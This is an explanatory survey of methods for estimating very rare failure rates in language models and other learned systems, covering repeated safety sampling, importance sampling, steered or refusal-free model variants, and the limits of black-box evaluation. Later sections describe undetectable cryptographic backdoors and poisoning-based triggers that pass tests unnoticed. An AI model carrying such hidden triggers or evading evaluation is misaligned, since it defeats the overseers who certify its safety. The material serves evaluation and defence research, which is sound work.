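A description in words is most useful for finding more inputs from a failing slice. A hospital can search its archive for collapsed lungs without drains, but to find more of "cluster 17" it would have to run the whole archive through the embedding network. If a slice held one input in 10,000, a tester sampling at random would need about half a million inputs to collect 50 from it.

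### Choosing which prompts to repeat

Testers may also miss a language model's failures because they try each prompt too few times. Since the model's output is partly random, it can answer a prompt safely five times and unsafely the sixth. If it fails on a prompt 2% of the time, the probability that five answers will all be safe is 0.98^5, or about 90%.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, propose using observed failures to choose which other prompts to test more times. They gave two small open models 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a benchmark for unsafe behaviour. They collected five answers to each prompt, then 150 more in a separate run. Another language model judged whether each answer was unsafe.

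| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers in the 5-answer run | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers in the 150-answer run | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with an unsafe answer in the 5-answer run | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with an unsafe answer in the 150-answer run | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts with an unsafe answer only in the 150-answer run | 790 | 214 |

The short run was enough to measure the average failure rate, but it missed about half of Qwen's failing prompts and most of Gemma's.

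To rank the prompts that had passed the short run, they trained a classifier on only the five-answer results. It predicted failure from a prompt's embedding and from features of its wording, such as length and readability. They scored each prompt with a version of the classifier trained without that prompt or any others with the same intent. They then used the 150-answer run as the fresh data.

Among the 10% of prompts ranked highest for Qwen, 40.8% produced an unsafe answer during the long run, compared with 16.0% of all prompts that had passed the short run. This top tenth contained 25.4% of the hidden failures, about 2.5 times as many as a random tenth would. For Gemma, the top tenth contained 18.7%, or about 1.9 times as many. Repeating Qwen's 493 highest-ranked prompts 150 times each takes about 74,000 answers and exposes 201 failing prompts, compared with about 79 for the same number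 of answers to randomly chosen prompts.

A much simpler rule, which ranked prompts by their similarity to the five closest prompts that had already failed, did almost as well, with gains of 2.4 times for Qwen and 1.7 times for Gemma. This suggests that failures cluster among prompts with similar meanings, even when each prompt fails only occasionally. A test on a second benchmark added little because each condition had only 2 to 21 hidden failures.

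The automated judge is the main reason for caution. It agreed with a human on only 80% of 200 answers, and even rare mistakes add up over many answers. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 1,000, a prompt that never fails would have a 14% chance of at least one flag in 150 answers. That is close to the 16% of Qwen's prompts with hidden failures, so some of those failures may be the judge's errors, and the classifier may partly have learned which prompts the judge tends to mislabel. Gemma's figure was only 3.8% with the same judge, which suggests false flags are rarer than one in 1,000, at least for Gemma's answers.

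Broadwater and Broadwater stress that a low rank doesn't show that a prompt is safe. About three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures and more than four-fifths of Gemma's lay outside the top tenth of the ranking. The method also needs some failures to learn from. In the short run, Qwen produced about 2,100 unsafe answers and Gemma about 180, but a model that was safe 99.99% of the time would have produced about three.

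## How can a failure rate too small to sample be estimated?

Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 10% takes about a million random tests. Importance sampling can greatly reduce this number by drawing more inputs from where failures are likely and then correcting the estimate for this oversampling.

As before, p(x) is the original probability of input x, and f(x) is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. (If the system's answers are partly random, f(x) is the probability of a wrong answer.) Let q(x) be the probability of x under the tester's new distribution. Then

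failure rate = Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x).

The second step multiplies and divides by q(x), which doesn't change the sum as long as q(x) isn't zero for any input that can cause a failure. The last sum is an average over inputs drawn from q. So the tester draws n inputs from q, gives each failure a weight of p(x)/q(x), adds up the weights, and divides the total by n. If an input comes up 500 times as often as it normally would, each failure on it counts as 1/500 of a failure.

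Suppose a test question contains one parameter with 1,000 equally likely values. The system fails 10% of the time when the value is 437 and never otherwise, so its failure rate is 1 in 10,000. A tester who suspects 437 uses it in half the runs and spreads the other half evenly over all 1,000 values. The value 437 then comes up in 50.05% of runs instead of 0.1%, so each failure is given a weight of 0.1/50.05, or about 0.002. In 1,900 runs, about 951 use 437 and about 95 of those fail. The estimated failure rate is 95 × 0.002/1,900, or 1 in 10,000.

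Let s be the share of runs that fail under the new distribution. If all failures have the same weight, the variance of one run divided by the square of its average is (1 − s)/s. Here s is about 5%, so this ratio is 19. Averaging n runs divides the ratio by n. A relative error of 10% corresponds to a ratio of 0.01, so 19/0.01, or 1,900, runs are enough. With uniform sampling, s is 1 in 10,000, and the same formula gives about a million runs.

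### A failing value nobody suspected

Suppose the system also fails 10% of the time when the value is 812, and the tester doesn't know this. The true failure rate is then 2 in 10,000. The 1,900 runs include 812 only about once on average, and there is a 91% chance that none of them fails on it. If none does, the tester still reports about 1 in 10,000, half the true rate. The 95% confidence interval, about 0.8 to 1.2 in 10,000, is narrow but excludes the true rate.

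In the other 9% of cases, the estimate is usually far too high. The value 812 comes up half as often as it normally would, so a failure on it has a weight of 2, a thousand times the weight of a failure on 437. One such failure raises the estimate to about 11.5 in 10,000. Statisticians call importance sampling unbiased because the high and low estimates average out to the true rate over many repetitions, but a tester who does it once will almost certainly get a misleading answer.

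Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that shows the cost of the oversight. The relative variance of one run is

(1 − s)/s + D/s,

where D measures how unevenly the new distribution favours the different failures. If an input accounts for a share a of all failures under the original distribution and a share b under the new one, D is the sum of a²/b over all failing inputs, minus 1. With 437 alone, D is zero. With both values, each accounts for half of the failures originally, but the new distribution gives 99.9% of them to 437 and 0.1% to 812. D is then about 250, and reaching a 10% error takes about 500,000 runs. Uniform sampling would need the same number at this failure rate, so one overlooked value has cancelled the entire saving.

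### Maths problems with 100,000 variants

Testers rarely know in advance which inputs to favour. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a program that learns which ones to favour from the failures it encounters. They turned nine school mathematics problems into templates whose names and numbers could be changed, which gave about 100,000 variants of each problem. They tested three small language models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b with little reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

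Each model answered a variant between 4 and 24 times and was scored on its most common answer, with ties treated as failures. Majority voting removes most random errors. If a model gets a variant wrong 10% of the time, a vote of 16 answers fails at most about once in 16,000, but if it makes the same mistake 90% of the time, the vote nearly always fails.

The remaining failures were often highly concentrated. In the clearest cases, one parameter value accounted for 81 to 86% of them:

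- Qwen had to work out how much sugar went into coffee from a ratio of teaspoons of sugar to cups of water. In 86% of its failures, the number of cups in the ratio was 1. The model tended to convert cups into teaspoons, which the question didn't call for.
- In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss's failures involved the fraction 2/7. In one answer, it calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12, which is one seventh.
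- In a problem about harvesting fruit, 81% of Gemini's failures involved a field of 35 hectares or square yards. It repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

To find such values, Kim and colleagues use the cross-entropy method:

1. Give every value of every parameter the same probability.
2. Draw a batch of variants, between 500 and 100,000, and collect those on which the model fails. If there are none, leave the probabilities alone and draw another batch.
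3. For each parameter value, work out its share of the failures. Weight each failure by p(x)/q(x), so that a value doesn't look worse merely because the program has been sampling it more.
4. Move each probability a tenth of the way towards that share.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten rounds.
6. Mix the result with the uniform distribution, which supplies 10, 30 or 50% of the final draws, and estimate the failure rate by importance sampling.

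The small steps keep one unusual batch from dominating. After ten rounds, each value still has at least 35% of its original probability. The mixing in step 6 also limits the weights. If 10% of draws are uniform, every variant comes up at least a tenth as often as it normally would, so no failure counts as more than ten.

The saving is the number of runs that uniform sampling needs divided by the number that this method needs for an equally narrow confidence interval. A run here means one vote. These are some results with 10% uniform draws:

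| Model | Problem | Answers per vote | Failure rate | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Fruit harvest | 4 | 0.87% | 1.06 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Fruit harvest | 8 | 0.13% | 2.75 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Fruit harvest | 16 | 0.095% | 156 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Popcorn | 16 | 2.6% | None |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Length of a fish | 4 | 0.15% | 3.7 times |
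| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Length of a fish | 16 | 0.061% | 16 times |
| gpt-oss-20b | Juggling | 24 | 0.034% | 4.5 times |

The 156-fold saving is exceptional. Kim and colleagues' measurements of concentration imply that, with votes of 16, nearly all of Gemini's failures on the fruit problem involved a single multiplication, which occurs in one in 540 variants. Its failures on the popcorn problem were widely spread, so the program had little to learn.

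The method can also distinguish between models that look equally good. On the fish problem with votes of 16, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate, but their failure rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen, a 2.4-fold range. That ranking applies only to this template, and on a problem about dice, Gemini failed 0.34% of the time, gpt-oss 2.6% and Qwen 7.2%.

### Where the cross-entropy method falls short

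Kim and colleagues point out that their method depends on failures being concentrated. It may help little when a model is weak at the task or when majority voting isn't used, because random errors hide the pattern. They tested only small models because the experiments take so many runs.

The program must also find some failures by chance before it can learn anything. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a first batch of 500 variants has only a 5% chance of containing one. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) explains that engineers who use the cross-entropy method on physical structures measure how close each test came to failure, so they can work through a series of increasingly rare intermediate regions. Answers to maths problems don't show how close the system came to failure.

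With votes of eight, gpt-oss had no failures on four of the nine templates and Gemini had none on five. Kim and colleagues left these templates out of their comparison of savings. Despite the paper's title, the lowest failure rate they estimated from actual failures was 0.017%, which is between three and four nines.

The savings may also be somewhat optimistic. The team had already collected answers to all the variants, so it could calculate the failure rate directly and check the confidence intervals against it. It reported savings only for settings whose 99% intervals contained that rate about 99% of the time. A tester with a new problem would have no known rate to check against.

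Another weakness is that the program learns a separate set of probabilities for each parameter. Suppose a system fails only when two parameters are equal, as in x − x. Every value of each parameter then appears equally often among the failures, so even thousands of failures would give the program no basis for changing its probabilities, and it could never learn the rule.

### Estimating a probability without finding a failure

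Importance sampling that relies on a search can't give a useful estimate if the search finds no failures. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared it with a method that doesn't need to find any. They gave three very small transformers random inputs of eight kinds, such as jumbled pieces of Python code that end in a colon. For each kind, they asked how often the model would choose a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely continuation. Using 4.3 billion random inputs, they picked tokens whose probability of being chosen was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method then estimated these probabilities with only 65,536 runs of the model.

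Their two importance sampling methods use gradients to find inputs that make the token more likely. One adjusts the probabilities at each position in the input separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one position at a time, so it can find combinations of input tokens that have this effect only together.

The alternative is to extrapolate from activations, the numbers inside the network. Just before choosing a token, the model computes a list of 512 of these. Wu and Hilton split each list into the component that matters most for the target token and a remainder. They then combine every component with every remainder, which turns 65,536 real lists into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and count how many would produce the target token. This works if the two parts are independent. A simpler version assumes that the gap between the target's score and the highest score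 follows a normal distribution.

Both importance sampling methods did better than the recombination method, which did better than the normal distribution. The position-by-position search was best on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton still see a need for extrapolation, because finding an input that produces a rare output can be infeasible even when the output's probability is easy to estimate. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose output looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen 256-bit output, but treating the outputs as random gives a probability of 1 in 2^256 for that output.

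Their comparison covers only single tokens and inputs whose positions are independent. They also adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known probabilities, which a tester would not normally have. Parulekar and Liu (2026) revisited the problem without this adjustment in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They report that searches for the rarest tokens often find nothing and so produce an estimate of zero, while recombination tends to overestimate.

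Their own method works in stages. It generates many artificial sets of activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If one set in ten passes each stage, nine stages are enough to estimate a probability of one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method did better than recombination on two of the three models and about the same on the other. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. The staged method depends on a statistical model of the activations, so it can also be wrong if real activations differ from that model in the extremes.

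### Rare inputs and rare outputs

Wu and Hilton's models always give the same output for the same input, so a failure is rare only if the inputs that cause it are rare. The same is true of a divider with a wrong table entry. A chatbot's answers are partly random, so it may also fail occasionally on a common input.

A failure rate of one in a million could mean that one input in a million always fails, or that every input fails once in a million attempts. In either case, trying a million different inputs once each has a 63% chance of producing a failure. Trying a single input a million times has the same chance if every input can fail, but will almost certainly find nothing if only one input in a million fails, because the tester is unlikely to have picked a failing one.

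In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) argue that safety tests have concentrated on varying the inputs and neglected rare outputs. They gave five small models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick the models into complying. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they collected 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the share of requests with a harmful answer rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

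As in Broadwater and Broadwater's experiment, another model judged the answers, so some of these apparent failures may be the judge's mistakes.

### Borrowing failures from an altered model

Angell and colleagues estimate such probabilities with fewer runs by sampling from an unsafe version of the same model. To create this version, they calculate the average difference between the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples and add it to the activations as the model generates text. This makes harmful answers more common. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Since a model produces one token at a time, this weight is a product of one ratio per token, and small differences can multiply into enormous ones over a long answer. To limit this, they mix in the original model's probabilities or switch back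 to the original model after the first few tokens.

The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Rewording a request could change the estimated failure rate by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million, but a rewording with the same meaning raised it to 19%. The brute-force checks used 10,000 answers, so they could confirm the high figure but not the low one. Even an accurate estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond to a paraphrase.

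Yang and colleagues instead train the altered model by changing its weights, and check their estimates for much rarer events. Their method needs a signal that tends to rise as failure becomes more likely, but no examples of failure. For example, if an AI agent might gain extra permissions and then delete data, the signal could be the probability that it issues a delete command. A signal that also covers harmless outputs wastes some runs, but one that leaves out a way of failing can make the estimate much too low.

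Tests of the method covered more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. For the simplest events, with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. For events rarer than one in 10 million on GPT-2, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

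An altered model can also help without any weights. Pernice and Aranguri blend Qwen 3 4B's next-token scores with those of a version that no longer refuses requests. They measure how often various blends comply with a harmful request, and find that the logarithm of this rate falls roughly in a straight line as the original model's share increases. If a blend with 40% of the original complies 10% of the time and one with 60% complies 1% of the time, the line predicts 0.01% for the original.

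They report that this takes up to 30 times fewer runs than direct sampling. But that figure measures how well the method separates requests that succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts from those that never do, which is easier than estimating each rate accurately. They also warn that the straight line is only an observation and may not hold elsewhere.

### Steering the original model's outputs

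Other methods start from the original model and favour outputs that seem to be heading for failure. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), the rare event is a hard-to-read passage from a model trained on simple children's stories. The method cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and uses a rule that favours less readable text to decide whether to keep it. It later corrects its estimates for this preference. With about as many generated tokens as direct sampling, it could estimate probabilities several orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could. Many of the least readable stories consisted largely of one repeated syllable.

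Dorman and colleagues say the most extreme estimates are probably right only to within an order of magnitude. Their method also needs a score that changes smoothly on the way to the rare event, such as readability, rather than a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an agent has deleted a database. When Yang and colleagues tried the approach on events with known probabilities below about one in 100,000, it never produced any of those events.

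Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, also sample only from the original model. Their method repeatedly pauses a set of unfinished answers and shifts sampling effort to those whose activations indicate they may lead to the rare event. It can neglect a route to failure that the activations don't reveal early enough.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

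A developer may care less about any one query than about the worst of the millions that users will send. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk from that worst query using a much smaller test. They first measure each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. They then extrapolate from how quickly the highest probabilities rise as the number of queries grows.

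Jones and colleagues' rule is that the negative logarithm of the highest probability falls as a power of the number of queries. Suppose the worst 1% of queries have a probability of at least 10^−6, and the worst 0.1% of at least 10^−3. The negative logarithm (base 10) has halved, from 6 to 3. If it halves again with every further tenfold step, the worst 0.01% of queries have a probability of at least 3%, and the worst 0.001% of at least 18%. Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten queries with the highest probabilities. The trend follows from the statistics of extreme values under fairly general conditions, but a test set may be too small for it to have appeared.

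The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, using versions of Claude from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted one curve to all the queries. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other ways of giving the same information.

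This approach covers both kinds of rarity, since it looks for rare queries and gives each one its own probability of failure. It assumes future queries will come from the same distribution as the test queries, which won't be true if attackers adapt. It also assumes the worst queries are more extreme versions of the ones already seen. If a particular phrase always made the model comply but appeared in only one query in 10 million, the ten worst queries in a test of 1,000 would not reveal it.

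### What each method assumes about unseen failures

| Method | What is rare | Assumption about what the tester hasn't seen |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method (Kim and colleagues) | Inputs | No large group of failures lies outside the values it has learned to favour |
| Gradient search with importance sampling (Wu and Hilton) | Inputs | The search has reached every important kind of failing input |
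| Recombined activations (Wu and Hilton) | Inputs | The two parts of the activations remain independent in extreme cases |
| Staged sampling of activations (Parulekar and Liu) | Inputs | The statistical model of the activations holds in extreme cases |
| Importance sampling from an altered model (Angell and colleagues; Yang and colleagues) | Outputs | The altered model fails in all the ways the original does, in similar proportions |
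| Blended models (Pernice and Aranguri) | Outputs | The straight line continues to the original model |
| Rewritten endings (Dorman and colleagues) | Outputs | The score leads to every important kind of failure |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Outputs | Activations reveal early which answers may fail |
| Forecasts from the worst queries (Jones and colleagues) | Both | The trend continues and the mix of queries stays the same |

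Testers can check some of these assumptions on events common enough to measure directly, but the methods are most useful for events too rare for that. Testers using importance sampling often check how much the weights vary, because a few very large weights can indicate a problem. Yang and colleagues use this check during training but warn that the weights they observe "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths". In the example with 1,000 parameter values, whenever the 1,900 runs miss the second failing value, every failure has the same weight, so the check detects no problem.

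## Can sampling ever certify a near-perfect system?

All the methods for estimating very low failure rates rely on assumptions about failures that nobody has seen. To certify a system, an evaluator must justify a claim that, under stated assumptions, its failure rate is below a stated bound or it never fails. A short proof shows that test results alone can't support such a claim if the bound is low enough.

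Take two systems. One is always right. The other gives the same answers except on a set of inputs with total probability e under the test distribution, and there it is wrong. A tester draws m random inputs. All of them miss the set with probability

(1 − e)^m.

When all m sampled questions miss the flawed system's errors, both systems produce the same record of questions and answers, so any procedure that judges by the record must give them the same verdict. The flawed system's chance of approval can therefore be at most 1 − (1 − e)^m lower than the perfect system's, where e is the flawed system's error rate.

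If e is one in a billion and the tester runs a million tests, the chance of missing the set is 99.9%. A procedure that approves the perfect system 95% of the time will then approve the flawed one at least 94.9% of the time, whatever statistical method it uses.

This is consistent with the 3/n bound, which is 3 in a million here, because the flawed system's failure rate is well below it. But a million tests can't show that a system fails less than once in a billion inputs, or that it never fails. To show either, the evaluator needs information beyond the test results.

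### Tests that the tester chooses

A tester who chooses inputs can often do much better than random testing, because a gradient, a score or a record of which code ran shows where to look next. Suppose there are no such clues. Someone has secretly given every possible input a random number between 0 and 1, and the system fails on exactly those inputs whose number is below e. However the tester picks the next input, it has probability e of failing, because earlier correct answers reveal nothing about its number. The chance that m chosen tests hit at least one failure is therefore at most

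m × e.

For a million tests and an e of one in a billion, that is 0.1%, the same as for random tests.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) shows that a program can follow such a rule without storing a number for every input. It can compute each number from a polynomial with m secret random coefficients, so the numbers for any m different inputs are independent.

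Srivastava uses this rule to ask how well an evaluator can estimate a model's risk in use. The risk is the average loss per answer, where a loss of 0 is harmless and 1 is the worst possible. An unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one except on certain trigger inputs. These have probability at most e in testing but at least δ in use, and L is the difference in average loss between trigger inputs and others. The evaluator sees only the model's answers and has no data from actual use. After m random tests, any method of estimating the risk has an average error, for at least one of the two models, of at least

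(δL/4) × (1 − e)^m.

The risks of the two models differ by at least δL. If the tests miss every trigger, the evaluator can only guess which model it is, and so will be wrong half the time. An estimate closer to the wrong model's risk is off by at least half the difference. Multiplying these two halves gives the quarter. (The bound is slightly cautious. When the records are identical, the errors for the two models add up to at least the whole difference, so the quarter could be a half.)

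Suppose triggers make up one in a billion inputs in testing but 1% of inputs in use, and the loss is 1 on triggers and 0 elsewhere. After a million tests, the bound is about 0.25 percentage points for models whose true risks are 0 and 1%. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that was tested in very little snow and bought by someone who lives somewhere snowy, which would put δ close to 1.

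For tests that the evaluator chooses, the corresponding bound is much weaker:

(eL/4) × (1 − me).

With the same numbers it is only one in four billion. A random rule that ignores how people use the system will on average cover the same small share e of the inputs in use. The risk is large only if something steers use towards the triggers.

Srivastava's third result supplies this with a trapdoor function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two parts and is a trigger if applying the function to the second part gives the first. Someone with the key can turn every input in use into a trigger, while an evaluator has to guess. But the result also requires that the evaluator can't compute the function forward. Otherwise the evaluator could make a trigger by choosing any second part and computing the first part from it. Srivastava states this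 condition, which makes the result narrower than it may first appear.

### Undetectable backdoors

An earlier construction doesn't have this weakness. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for judging loan applications. The program is accurate, but it contains a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets the company get any application approved by slightly changing the details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

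The construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The program treats part of each application as a message and the rest as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the program overrides its normal answer. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find an application on which this program differs from the version without the override, whether by testing it or by reading its code. Someone who reads the code might still notice that it checks signatures.

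The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on this assumption, which nobody has proved.

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor that someone with the complete network and its training data can't detect. It works for certain simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that stay fixed during training. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, but draws these numbers from a specially designed distribution. For one type of network, distinguishing them from ordinary random numbers would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are infeasible.

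With this backdoor, every input has a close neighbour that gets the opposite answer. Any efficient test that reliably approved networks of this type without the backdoor would also approve the backdoored ones. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to networks whose layers are all trained afterwards.

### Do accidental failures hide as well?

The proof about random tests doesn't depend on why a system fails, so it covers the Pentium's division table as well as a planted trigger. The results about chosen tests require failures that follow a secret rule and give no clues to it. Accidental failures usually do give clues, because they come from the way the system works. Coe worked out the Pentium's rule, which no secret key protected, from 23 wrong reciprocals. Srivastava likewise points out that the bounds come from models built as worst cases and don't imply that ordinary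 trained models behave this way.

Some evidence also suggests that ordinary training does not easily produce perfectly hidden triggers. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training installs a trigger rule this way, the training procedure has learned the rule from those labels. A defender who has the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the rule. The attacker therefore can't use this route to install a rule that is infeasible to learn from examples.

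Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's and defender's success rose together as the number of examples grew. When recovering the secret was as hard as a standard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

The defender in this argument already has inputs that set off the trigger, and finding the first one may still be very hard. The theorem also doesn't directly cover accidental failures, which may come from gaps in the training data rather than from something the system learned from the labels. So the hidden-trigger results rule out a search method guaranteed to work on every possible system, but they give little reason to expect a search of a particular system to fail.

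### A simulator with one rule missing

An accidental omission can be harmful without being hidden if a system is tested mostly on different inputs from those it meets in use. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies game simulators written by a language model. Each simulator must first reproduce every move in a sample of random games. A planning program then uses it to look ahead and choose moves.

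The main experiment used a chess-like game on a 5 × 5 board with one added rule. If the game reaches 100 moves, counting both players, the side with more pieces wins. This rule decides only 2.5% of random games, which usually end sooner, but about half of the games between competent programs.

Aguilar Martín left the rule out of the instructions and had the language model write 20 simulators. Each was checked on about 40 random games, with about a 36% chance that the rule would decide none of them. Nine simulators passed, and the rule decided no game in any of their samples. The ten simulators whose samples did include a game decided by the rule all failed.

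A planner using one of the nine approved simulators scored 34.5% against an opponent with the correct rules, counting draws as half a win. A planner with the correct rules scored 49.9% against the same opponent. The language model's simulators might have contained other mistakes, so Aguilar Martín also tested a hand-written simulator that lacked only this rule. A planner using it scored 40.4% over 2,400 games, compared with 49.5% for the correct version. The missing rule affected less than 1% of the positions that the planner reached, so it barely lowered measured average accuracy.

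This omission was common enough that 117 random games would have had a 95% chance of revealing it. To show that a larger sample doesn't always help, Aguilar Martín built a small game with hidden information and a deliberately faulty simulator. The simulator passed all 8,156 checks in 2,000 random games, and the planner that relied on it then lost every game it played. When Aguilar Martín replaced one of the random games with a game from the distribution that mattered, play by a competent planner, the check found four errors and rejected the simulator.

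### When a sample is enough

Sampling can certify a system when the accuracy target is modest and the tester can draw from the operating distribution. Suppose a company wants a program to read a fixed archive of a million scanned forms. It picks 3,000 at random, checks the program's readings and finds no errors. With 95% confidence, the program misreads fewer than one form in 1,000. This works however many different forms are possible, and the distribution can't change because the archive is fixed. The program may still misread several hundred forms, and they could all be of the same kind.

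Testing can also certify that a system never fails if the input space is small enough to test every input. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has 5,478 positions that can occur in play, and Aguilar Martín checked a simulator on all of them. The simulator was correct on every query the planner would make, though it wrongly listed legal moves in some finished games. Going through every input in order is better than sampling at random. Two 8-bit numbers form 65,536 pairs, but a tester who drew pairs at random would need about 920,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing them all.

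For larger input spaces, the evaluator needs a proven connection between the inputs in the sample and the rest. A common one is a Lipschitz bound, which limits how quickly a system's output can change as its input changes. Suppose both the system's output and the correct output change by at most L per unit of distance. The gap between them then changes by at most 2L per unit. If they differ by η at some input, they must still differ by more than a tolerance t everywhere within a distance of

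(η − t)/(2L).

An error of that size can't be confined to a single point, so random tests have some minimum chance of hitting it. With an error of 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and an L of 5, the distance is 0.09. If inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, a random test has an 18% chance of landing within that distance of an error in the middle of the range. But the bound helps much less as inputs get longer. If each input consists of ten such numbers, the chance is below one in 28 million.

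It also fails where the output jumps. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), a follow-up, applies this argument to simulators of moving objects, including a cart that stops instantly when it hits a wall. No Lipschitz bound holds at the wall. In one region, the random tests were dense enough to rule out an error of this size in any simulator with a moderate L, but only 1.9% of the queries from a planner that had no information about the wall fell there.

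Structure can also help an evaluator judge one particular input. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who receives a random trigger input and changes a function's answer on it, while changing at most a share e of all answers. The defender gets a function and one input, and must decide whether that input is a trigger. One strategy is to learn from random examples what the answer should be, then compare it with the function's answer. The rarer the altered answers, the less they disturb this learning.

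With unlimited computing power, the defender can almost always succeed if e is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible the possible functions are by the largest number of inputs to which they can assign every combination of yes and no answers. In practice, computing power is limited, and whether detection is feasible depends on the type of function. For small decision trees and uniformly random inputs, detection takes no longer than running the tree once. Under cryptographic assumptions, detection is infeasible for general circuits.

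### Randomised smoothing

Large neural networks seldom come with a useful Lipschitz bound, but an evaluator can use randomised smoothing to build a system around the network that has one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the standard guarantee for this method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The smoothed classifier takes many copies of an image, each with random noise added to every pixel, and returns the network's most common answer.

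Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that the network gives the most common answer to a noisy copy. If p is more than one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image within a distance of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here a normally distributed quantity has probability p of being less than Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 when p is one half and 2.33 when p is 99%. As the image changes, Φ⁻¹(p) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, for any network. The answer therefore keeps its majority until the image has moved at least R. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, R is 1.16. The distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes in pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. A distance of 1 is enough to change one colour value from 0 to full brightness, or 1,000 values by about 3% of that range each.

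The indistinguishability proof doesn't apply to smoothing because smoothing makes no claim about the original network. The network could fail on a billionth of the noisy copies, or even on the image itself, with almost no effect on the vote. The evaluator only has to show that p is above, say, 99%, using noise from a distribution they chose and know exactly.

The evaluator runs the network on n noisy copies and calculates a lower limit on p. Cohen and colleagues usually used 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence. Even if every copy gets the same answer, the lower limit is 0.001^(1/n), so R can't exceed about 3.8σ, or 3.2σ with 10,000 copies. Certifying much larger distances this way quickly becomes impractical.

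Results have improved considerably since 2019. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, first remove most of the noise with a diffusion model, then classify the cleaned image with a network trained on cases where the cleaning went badly. The table gives the percentage of images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, that each method both classified correctly and certified to a given distance:

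| Certified distance | Cohen and colleagues (2019) | Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% |

The newer figures come from only 100 test images, so the 74% could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 82%. On unaltered images, the newer classifier was right at most 79% of the time, so although it offers a strong guarantee about many individual images, it is far from perfect overall.

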